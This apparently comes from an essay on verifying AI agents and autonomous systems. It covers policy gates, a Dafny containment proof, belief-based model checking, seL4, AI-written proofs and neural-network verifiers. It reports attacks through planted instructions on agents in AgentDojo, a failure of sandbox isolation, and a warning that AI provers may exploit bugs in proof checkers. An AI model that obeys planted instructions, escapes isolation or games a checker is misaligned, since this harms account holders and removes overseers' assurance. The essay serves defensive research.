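A gate cannot make an agent find an acceptable way to finish. On one task, the agent failed all five times because it kept running into the same refusal. Gates also add little where the tools already enforce the policy. On eight retail tasks with such tools, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 without gates to 37 with them. The difference may be due to chance, and a bug in one gate explained much of it.

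### Compiling a written policy into gates

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time for every policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into gates automatically. The system splits the policy into clauses and asks a language model to express each as a rule, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, checks the proposed rules mechanically, and keeps those that a majority of the attempts produced. The finished gate uses no language model. It takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages, and ignores anything the agent asserts.

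The mechanical checks were necessary. In the retail policy, the clause requiring the agent to identify the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until identification, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past it. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 had a similar defect, as did 7 of the 53 for retail. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The checks don't catch every defect, since two rules can each pass and still block each other's tools.

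A rule can also work as written and misrepresent the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to old conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. They also found a less obvious error in the airline rules. The gate refused some customers who wanted only to move to a better cabin, although the policy allows this even for basic economy tickets.

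To measure violations, Yu and colleagues used separate hand-written rules, so that the gate was not marking its own work. The agent was Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters:

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
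| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The first row depends on how one reads the policy's requirement that customers confirm changes. In the table, every change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the ungated rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%, but the retail gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears. Most of the remaining violations involved a clause, or a tool covered by a clause, that the compiled rules had left out.

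The differences in tasks completed (second row) may be due to chance. The gate did make the airline agent more consistent. Its chance of succeeding in all three runs of the same task rose from 23% to 37%.

Some of the airline gains come from stopping the agent from making any changes. In a repeat of the test with another model, Llama 3.3, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8% while the number of changes fell from 413 to 28 over 250 runs. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs with the gate therefore made no changes. The benchmark evidently contains many requests that the agent should refuse, so an airline whose customers mostly make permissible requests might gain less from the gate.

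Each check took about 3 microseconds on average. For comparison, Yu and colleagues built a gate in which a language model reads the conversation before every change. This gate needed 347 model calls over 250 runs and lengthened the average run from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, with no significant difference in task success.

Yu and colleagues also tested their gates against the planted instructions in AgentDojo. The benchmark has no written policies, so they wrote one for each of its four settings:

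| Setting | Attacks succeeding, no gate | Attacks succeeding, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The loss of usefulness was greatest on Slack, a messaging service, because the agent may act only on people, channels and links the user has named. Many legitimate requests there require the agent to act on something it finds by reading, such as a link to an article a colleague has posted. The rule cannot distinguish such a link from one planted by an attacker. Bank customers more often name the person they want to pay, or have paid that person before.

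The zeros in the table mean that no attacker reached the benchmark's goal. In 8 of the 288 banking runs under attack, the agent still made a payment that the planted instructions prompted and the policy allowed. The gate enforced its rules correctly, but the rules did not capture everything the account holder wanted. The authors also wrote the policies for this benchmark themselves, partly with these attacks in view, though the airline and retail policies came with τ²-bench. Their company has not released the software.

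### A proof about the gate's own code

Jilk expected a governor to be fairly easy to verify by hand, and Moon and Varshney (2026) have now proved a theorem about one in *Containment Verification*. They studied PocketFlow, a small agent framework, which is ordinary software that runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model chooses. They wrote a version of PocketFlow's main loop in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about programs, and enforced three rules: the agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

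The proof treats the language model as a source of arbitrary actions. Dafny lets a programmer declare a procedure without any content, and the proof must then hold for every value the procedure could return. Moon and Varshney's argument has four steps:

1. They describe the framework by a simple abstract model and prove that it obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions.
2. They prove that the detailed design starts in a state that matches the abstract model, and that each of its steps matches an abstract step for the same action.
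3. They prove that if an abstract step obeys the rules, so does the detailed step that matches it.
4. It follows by induction that every run of the detailed design obeys the rules.

The proof does not depend on assumptions about the language model's training, intelligence or intentions. A more capable model can choose its actions more cleverly, but only from the same set, and the proof covers every sequence of those actions. Checking the proof took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

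The value of this guarantee depends on which actions are available. In the proof, PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework offers an action such as "run any command", the guarantee can be no stronger than the restrictions on that command. An approved list of tools has a similar weakness, because if email is on the list, the three rules don't restrict whom the agent may write to.

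The specification can also be empty without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write specifications and proofs from a template of safety properties. In some runs, the template had no place for the actions that mattered in the program under study. A model that could see the program's code left the corresponding part of the specification blank, so the safety condition was true only because it applied to nothing. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three additional checks meant to catch bad specifications.

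The theorem also assumes that everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney exclude effects that bypass it, along with faults in the Python software, the operating system and the hardware. They recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, but this requires separate evidence that the sandbox isolates the agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that in July 2026 the isolation OpenAI had assumed in one of its evaluations did not hold.

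Moon and Varshney also leave out properties of content, such as truthfulness, because the proof covers the form of an action and not the meaning of the text inside it. A verified gate can ensure that the assistant sends email only to approved addresses, but an email may still deceive its reader, and no check on the action can control what the reader then does.

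## A satellite and a rescue robot verified by what they believe

A gate works the same way whatever an agent's reasons for proposing an action. Computer scientists in Liverpool and Sheffield instead tried to verify those reasons. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), which Jilk later criticised, outlines the method. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the programs, properties and running times in a companion paper that was already under review in 2013.

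### Beliefs, goals and plans

The method is for systems in which a control system handles continuous quantities, such as how hard to fire a thruster, and a separate program, the decision-maker, uses beliefs, goals and intentions to choose what to do next. A belief is a stored statement that the program currently treats as true, such as "thruster x is broken", though it may be false. A goal is a state that the program is meant to reach, and an intention is a goal for which it has selected a plan.

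Programmers write the plans in advance. In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, a plan for the goal "eat" applies if the list of beliefs contains "has money" but not "has food". Its steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add "eaten" to the list. Every choice comes from a particular plan and particular beliefs, so an inspector can find out why the program made it.

Other software translates measurements into beliefs. A satellite's control system might record a fuel pressure of 65.3, but the decision-maker only needs a belief about whether the thruster is broken. The decision-maker therefore has far fewer possible states than the whole satellite.

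### Searching every run

Dennis and colleagues verify the decision-maker by model checking, an exhaustive search of a program's possible runs. Their tool runs the program until more than one thing could happen next, for example because a sensor may or may not report a survivor. It saves the state, follows one possibility, and later returns to follow the others. It abandons a run when it reaches a state it has already examined. If a run breaks the property, the tool reports it so that a programmer can see what went wrong.

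The search is certain to finish only if the program has finitely many states, so the method does not conflict with Rice's theorem. It can also settle liveness properties, which cannot be settled from a finite record of a run. An endless run through finitely many states must repeat some of them, so the tool looks for a reachable loop in which the awaited event never happens. If there is none, the event always happens eventually.

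This model checker runs the decision-maker's actual code, whereas many others search a simplified description of the software. Running the code is slower but avoids the risk that the description is wrong.

The robot's surroundings are a bigger problem because nobody has an accurate model of them. Dennis and colleagues therefore restate the properties in terms of the agent's beliefs. "Nothing bad ever happens" becomes "the agent never believes that something bad happens", and "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good happens". To check these, the tool only needs a list of the perceptions that could reach the decision-maker. It tries every combination of them, including unlikely ones.

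The paper's logical formula for the first property is stricter than the property's wording. The formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, so a robot with no beliefs satisfies the wording but not the formula.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They compare this to how we judge people. Someone who considers all the information they have and competently makes the safest choice has behaved safely, even if the information was wrong. If a verified robot does harm, the cause should be an inaccurate belief rather than a decision to accept a known danger.

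### The rescue robot

In the first example, a robot searches collapsed buildings, modelled as a grid of three by three squares, for a trapped person. Its sensors detect the person only from the same square. The robot goes to an unchecked square, marks it as empty if the sensors report nobody, and moves on. The tool confirmed two properties:

- Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.
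- If the robot never believes that it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares it will at some point believe that it is there.

Neither property implies that the robot finds anyone. To prove that it does, Dennis and colleagues assume that the sensors report a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Suppose the robot never believes that it sees the person. By the second property, it will eventually believe that it is in the person's square. Since its beliefs about its location are correct, it is in that square and the sensors report the person, which contradicts the supposition. The robot must therefore find the person. An automatic theorem prover confirmed this for the nine squares. If the person can move, the proof fails because the two might keep missing each other.

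The assumption about movement matters a great deal, because the robot's plans in the published program add the belief "I am in this square" just before sending the command to move there. If the wheels are stuck, the robot can work through all nine squares in its list of beliefs without moving and conclude that the area is empty, and both verified properties will still hold.

### The satellites

The satellite software is a harder test because its programmers did not originally write it with verification in mind. A satellite in low Earth orbit can contact a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to deal with many faults by itself. In this example, each satellite had to take its place in a formation and switch to a second fuel line if the first broke. A separate program assigned the places.

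Dennis and colleagues ran the searches on a laptop. The table gives some of their results. "States" means the number of combined states of the program and the property.

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed and no thruster breaks, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds but any of three thrusters may break, it eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
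| If only thruster x may break, and planning, manoeuvres and repairs succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The lead program never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| If all satellites respond, then after a square formation the lead program eventually believes they have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The searches found mistakes that simulation and testing had missed. The program had no plan for some rapid sequences of events, such as a report that a thruster had broken again just after its repair. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another bug, in which a request to change position during a repair could make a satellite try to move to two places at once.

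The table also shows how quickly the search grows. The third property covers only one thruster because a version with all three was too large to check in a reasonable time. In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that the decision-maker should be as small as possible, because verifying a very large one is likely to be infeasible.

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, also object to the amount of computing required. They designed a simpler kind of decision-maker that software can translate into a probabilistic model. A checker can then calculate how likely the agent is to reach a goal if, say, a sensor is right 98% of the time, but someone still has to find out how reliable the sensor is.

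### Provably good intentions

Jilk begins the case against layered designs with an extreme example. Suppose an agent has a component that outputs "good" or "bad" to indicate whether the agent has chosen a good or bad action. The developers write the component to always output "good", and they easily prove that it does. The agent now has provably good intentions, but the rest of its software can do anything.

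Jilk accepts that the method of Fisher, Dennis and Webster is not as empty as this, since their decision-maker directs the rest of the system. But he objects that they make verification tractable by leaving out the hard part, which is interpreting perceptions and carrying out decisions. The rescue robot with stuck wheels, for example, searches only one square, even though the proof that it intends to search every square is correct.

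Jilk thinks the meaning of the rules is an even deeper problem for a general artificial intelligence. An agent that has the rule "never kill a human" and can reliably recognise humans still needs a definition of killing. Developers could list methods, such as weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete, and an agent that gained reward from a death would find a method not on it. They could instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", but would then have to define "cause", which raises questions about responsibility and risk.

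The part about reward applies to agents that search for new ways to reach a goal. The satellite's decision-maker only chooses among plans that programmers wrote, so it cannot look for loopholes, though a badly written plan could still cause a death. The difficulty of defining "kill" affects any agent with a rule that uses the word, including one behind a gate. This is a validation problem that layered designs neither create nor solve.

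Fisher, Dennis and Webster write that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its overall effects, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. The companion paper says much the same. Jilk acknowledges that they discuss consequences at length, but complains that they do not separate intentions from actions as clearly. His complaint is partly fair. Their logic has different symbols for intentions and actions, but an "action" is an instruction to the control system, which may carry it out badly.

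Dennis and colleagues also have a good reason for limiting their proofs to what the agent believes. A proof about a robot and its surroundings together depends on assumptions about the surroundings, and they point out that these can be buried in a simulation's code, where users never see them. In their method, the theorem itself includes the assumptions, such as that the person stays still.

Explicit assumptions also let researchers combine proofs. Dennis and colleagues wrote a decision-maker for a car's cruise control and verified that it accelerates only when it believes that the car is a safe distance from the one in front. Other researchers had already proved that cars following this rule do not collide, using a formula for the safe distance based on speeds, braking power and reaction time. Together, the two results support a conclusion about collisions as well as beliefs. That conclusion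 still depends on the car measuring speeds and distances correctly and on its brakes working as the formula assumes.

### From beliefs to certificates

The certification framework that Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2020 extends this division of labour. It has three layers:

- The reactions layer controls movement from moment to moment, as an autopilot does.
- The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the rules of the air.
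- The principles layer decides what to do in unforeseen situations, including whether to break a rule.

For example, a failing drone may have to choose between entering a forbidden but unpopulated area and crashing in a populated one. The principles layer should choose the forbidden area.

The layers need different kinds of evidence. Model checking suits the rules layer well, and researchers have also used it to check ethical decisions in the principles layer. In the reactions layer, it soon requires either difficult numerical methods or very rough approximations. Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out", because its results are only as accurate as the description of the system and the requirements.

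They therefore pay more attention than the earlier papers to where requirements come from. They suggest starting with the licence that a person needs for the same job, then adding what examiners take for granted. No rule tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, but software may need one. Regulators should also specify how much work the system must do, since an air traffic control program could prevent all conflicts by grounding every plane. Certification under the framework covers perception and movement, which partly answers Jilk's objection, but the framework does not prove that they work in an open environment.

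### A robot in a nuclear store

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied the method to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate safety agent can stop it. The robot is required to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The safety agent has a single plan. When it receives the belief "too close", it sends a stop command and adds the belief "stopped".

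The model checker cannot handle deadlines, so Benjumea and colleagues verified the weaker property that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. This replaces a safety property with a liveness property, which a robot would satisfy even if it stopped an hour after hitting a drum of waste.

The property also comes close to Jilk's extreme example. The plan itself adds the belief "stopped", so the property would remain true even if a programmer deleted the stop command. The published code for the simulated perceptions also generates "stopped" at random but never "too close". Unless another part of the software supplied the belief "too close", the property held only because the situation it describes never arose.

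The robot's safety does not depend on this proof alone. A small program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the motors, and replaces them with zero when the safety agent has asked for a stop. Benjumea and colleagues proved in Dafny that a model of this program does so. They also moved obstacles into the robot's path in a laboratory, and it stopped every time. They do not claim to have verified the sensors or the safety of the whole system, and they note that stopping near a hazard may itself be dangerous.

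Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report on a 2024 workshop whose participants included Dennis and Fisher. They conclude that the problem of assurance for autonomous systems "remains unresolved". In one of their case studies, a robot arm for catching space debris, tests on real hardware revealed problems with requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. A proof about decisions cannot detect this kind of problem.

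### Agents without a list of beliefs

Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off between programs with explicit logic, which are often easier to verify, and machine learning, which usually works better on large problems. Agents built on language models use machine learning, and they have no list of beliefs that a model checker could check.

A language model agent may write "the backup is complete" before it deletes the original files, but it might have deleted them whatever it had written. In contrast, the satellite's decision-maker keeps a list of beliefs, and a plan that requires the belief "thruster x is broken" cannot run unless that belief is on the list. Researchers can look for signals inside a language model that correlate with what it treats as true, but a correlation doesn't support an exhaustive proof.

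This makes it difficult to tell an accident from a deliberate choice, which the method was mainly meant to do. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had already set aside agents controlled by neural networks because the reasons for their actions are often opaque. The distinction still matters to Sifakis (2026), who argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, as well as on its behaviour.

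One way to keep the method is to limit neural networks to narrow tasks. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for nuclear robots in which neural networks do tasks such as classifying images, while a program with explicit beliefs makes the decisions. An inspector could ask the robot why it can't go to a certain place, and the robot would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it.

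A language model could play a similar role in an office by turning each email into a belief such as "the customer wants a refund". A model checker could then try every combination of these beliefs and verify what the decision-maker does in each case. The proof would not show that the language model had turned the email into the correct belief. The office would also lose much of the benefit of a language model, because the agent could only follow plans written in advance.

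Agents that learn are hard to verify even if their beliefs are explicit. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that verifying them before deployment is not enough, because they may acquire beliefs and goals that nobody considered. Costantini proposes that they also check themselves against logical rules while running, and correct their behaviour if they break one.

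*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an approach that does not require access to an agent's beliefs. It takes its idea of autonomy from the same tradition of agents with beliefs and intentions, but focuses on contracts that govern what an agent may do, including when a language model makes the decisions. Such a contract can limit an agent's actions without establishing why the agent chose them.

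## Proofs about one system: a kernel and a collision-avoidance network

Jilk's theorem does not rule out a proof about a single agent, but Jilk doubted that developers could bear the burden, since every revision of the code needs a new proof. Learning makes the proof harder, because it has to cover every history of perceptions that the agent might learn from. In 2016, Jilk expected the burden to stay very high without "some breakthrough innovation in the methods of software theorem proving".

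Two well-documented cases show how much work proof has required and how much remains. They are an operating-system kernel, which does not learn, and a family of small neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. The seL4 kernel is deliberately small. It switches between programs, controls their access to memory and passes messages between them, but leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel always does what its specification requires.

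The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, which differ in how much they leave open. For the part that decides which program runs next, they are roughly as follows:

- The abstract specification allows the kernel to pick any program that is ready to run, or to idle.
- The executable specification fixes the choice. The kernel searches its queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first program that is ready.
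- The C code does the same search with the actual data structures in memory.

Klein and colleagues proved that every step of the C code matches a step in the executable specification, and that every step there matches one that the abstract specification allows. Anyone checking whether a condition always holds after a kernel call can therefore study the abstract specification, which is a third as long as the code. Moon and Varshney used the same kind of argument for their agent framework.

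The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop, and cannot be subverted by a malformed request, no matter what the programs running on it do, whether through bugs or malice. This holds for an AI agent running as an ordinary program, however capable it is, but the proof doesn't restrict what the agent does with the access people have given it.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C code and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimate that the proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years.

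Verification of the kernel's C code uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 that student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Most came from ordinary mistakes, such as typing errors or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

### What a change costs

Jilk's complaint that developers must prove each version separately suggests that they start again every time. Klein and colleagues had to change the kernel several times during the project, and they found that the cost varied enormously:

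| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | not reported | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A call that bundles several existing calls | 1 day | less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

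The last change was small but took 17% of the original proof effort. Much of the proof consists of more than 150 invariants, which are statements that every kernel operation must leave true, such as "only the idle thread is ever in the idle state". The new permissions were created and destroyed in the middle of other operations. This broke several invariants, and the team had to revise them and prove them again for the whole kernel. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had anticipated this kind of problem in their 1979 critique of formal verification.

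So Jilk was right about changes that affect the whole design, but exaggerated how much work local ones require. He also left out work that verification avoids. Klein and colleagues point out that a verified kernel no longer needs the implementation bug fixes that developers of ordinary software constantly make.

Size is a more serious obstacle to verifying a large agent this way. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Splitting a system into ten independent modules could in theory cut the total effort to a tenth. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would together almost certainly be longer than the original. The parts of seL4 depend on one another too much to be split this way.

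### Where verified software still fails

Klein and colleagues write that "verification can never be absolute", and they list what their theorem assumes. In 2009 the list included the C compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware. The team has since removed the compiler from the list for some processors by using separate tools to prove that the compiled program behaves as the C code requires. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The proofs still assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that any device that can write to memory without going through the processor behaves as it should. The proof that secrets don't leak also ignores timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

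Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and that they don't yet cover a newer version that strictly limits each task's processor time. Faulty hardware can void any of their guarantees. Still, seL4 now runs in mass-produced electric cars, and nobody at a 2021 hacking conference managed to break into a drone that used it.

A short list of assumptions is useful only if people check what is on it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers and has to hold them consistent when messages arrive late or a machine fails. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, bombarded the servers with unusual network traffic, and found 16 bugs:

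- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces, because its programmers had assumed that a single read would return all of it. A client could also smuggle in extra commands by putting a line break in the name of an item it asked for.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs.
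- Two were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for such bugs, which are common in mature systems without proofs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result is encouraging because the proofs worked where the developers applied them. The 16 bugs they did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code on the border between proved and unproved parts, and a testing toolkit they wrote for this border could detect 13 of them.

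An inspector would worry most about an autonomous agent's interface with the outside world. A database server interacts with the world through network packets and files, which have published formats, but a robot does so through cameras and motors, and no document describes everything a camera might see.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, language models were little help with proofs of this kind. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why existing models struggled. Paraskevopoulou's own project was already more ambitious. Under her guidance, an AI system produced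 one large proof about a compiler.

By the autumn, two researchers at MIT had a proof of a whole kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use, with AI agents writing the proofs. Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind. The comparison with seL4 shows how the cost has moved:

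| | seL4 in 2009 | xv6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them proved | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Time | about 20 person-years, including tools | 102 days, including the framework |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Compiler | assumed correct | not assumed correct |
| Every kernel call finishes | proved | not proved |

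If both authors worked on it full time, 102 days is a little over half a person-year. The proof is about 240 times as long as the code, but nobody has to read it because a proof checker checks every line. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did have to plan the proof, designing the framework and its layers themselves and giving the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

The main theorem limits what may appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages, even if the power fails and the machine restarts. The theorem covers the kernel and a few small programs. It is a safety property, which a machine that never printed anything would satisfy, so the researchers ran the system to check that it does print. They have not proved that one program cannot spy on another. They found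 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of the processor.

Other projects have applied the method much more widely. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. That is more than ten times as long as the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, which Yates put at about 17 million lines of Lean. The software proofs are long because there is so much code, not because the mathematics is deep, but together the two results suggest that the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle.

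Verification has also become cheaper. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) estimates a cost of $350 per line of code for seL4. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line for cryptographic programs with AI-written proofs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because cryptographic functions are more self-contained than a kernel. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes a collection of security software that AI agents both wrote and verified, estimates that costs have fallen by a factor of 20 to 40.

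This looks like the breakthrough that Jilk made an exception for. It removes most of the work of writing a proof, and probably much of the work of repairing one after a change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, have since moved their entire proof from one proof language to another, which few teams would have attempted by hand.

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to trust the checker. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, advises readers to run several tests on AI-generated Lean code before they accept that it proves what its authors say. Lean's checker had a bug in the summer of 2026 that could let a false proof through, and AI systems trained to get proofs accepted may exploit such bugs. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A user can run the same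 proof through all of them, so a mistake would have to get past several independent programs. Claude wrote one of these checkers under heavy human supervision and proved that it accepts no contradictions, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent.

### Choosing what to prove

A proof checker cannot verify that a theorem is the one people needed. *The Prover Is the Judge* gives an example from a program for secure remote login. The agent that wrote the program swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof went through and was correct, but nobody had specified the order of the fields. The program even completed the opening exchange of messages with OpenSSH, a standard program, but the first encrypted message failed.

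Anthropic's project avoided much of this difficulty by choosing properties that are easy to state. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the libraries already had automated tests, which feed each library many odd inputs and check for crashes. Software converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, finding hundreds of bugs in the process. Nearly every program should meet the requirement not to crash, but an image-decoding library can meet it and still get all the colours wrong.

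For anything more specific, people have to write down what they expect. Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answer that the specification is shorter and simpler than the code, so people can find its faults more easily. The seL4 team also proved that the specification itself protects secrets and prevents unauthorised changes. But Heiser grants that nobody can prove a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because expectations are informal.

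Kernels are a favourable case because programmers have built them for decades and know what one should do, and other software soon exposes misunderstandings, as OpenSSH did. Jilk made a similar point about microprocessors, whose specifications stay fairly stable because engineers have built them before. He expected the specification of a general artificial intelligence to keep changing while people worked out how to build one. Proofs that take little work make it easier to keep up with such changes, but they don't help anyone decide what the next specification should require.

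### A network that advises aircraft

Neural networks are a different problem because nobody writes their code line by line. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers trained 45 small networks to replace. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

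Katz and colleagues verified these networks in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. One of their ten properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. They had to express this in numbers so that the program could check it. For example, "straight ahead" meant within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's nose, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet.

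Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once each neuron is fixed as on (passing on a positive total) or off, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values.

A toy network shows how this leads to a proof. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes x − 0.5, the other computes 0.5 − x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 0.5.

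1. If only the first neuron is on, the output is x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5 because x is at most 1.
2. If only the second is on, the output is 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5 because x is at least 0.
3. If both are off, the output is 0.
4. Both cannot be on, since x would have to be both above and below 0.5.

These four cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. With 300 neurons there are 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex checks far fewer because it considers a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately only when it cannot make progress otherwise, and because the limits on the inputs often determine whether a neuron is on or off.

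Even so, the searches were slow. Katz and colleagues needed roughly eight hours in total to check the property about an aircraft straight ahead on 42 networks. Another property took about 50 hours for a single network, and five searches ran out of time. Reluplex also found inputs for which networks violated some of the properties. Verifiers then improved quickly. ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, and by 2021 the best entrants could settle nearly all of its 186 questions within about two minutes each.

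The example weakens Jilk's argument about learning. The networks had learned from millions of table entries, but the proof needed to cover only their finished parameters, not the learning process. If engineers retrain a network, they can run the verifier again without writing a new proof. The argument still holds for an agent that keeps changing its parameters in use, since a proof about one set of parameters doesn't cover later changes.

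The theorem is also narrow. It doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away, a faulty distance sensor, or whether following the advice prevents a collision.

### Larger networks, and properties without a formula

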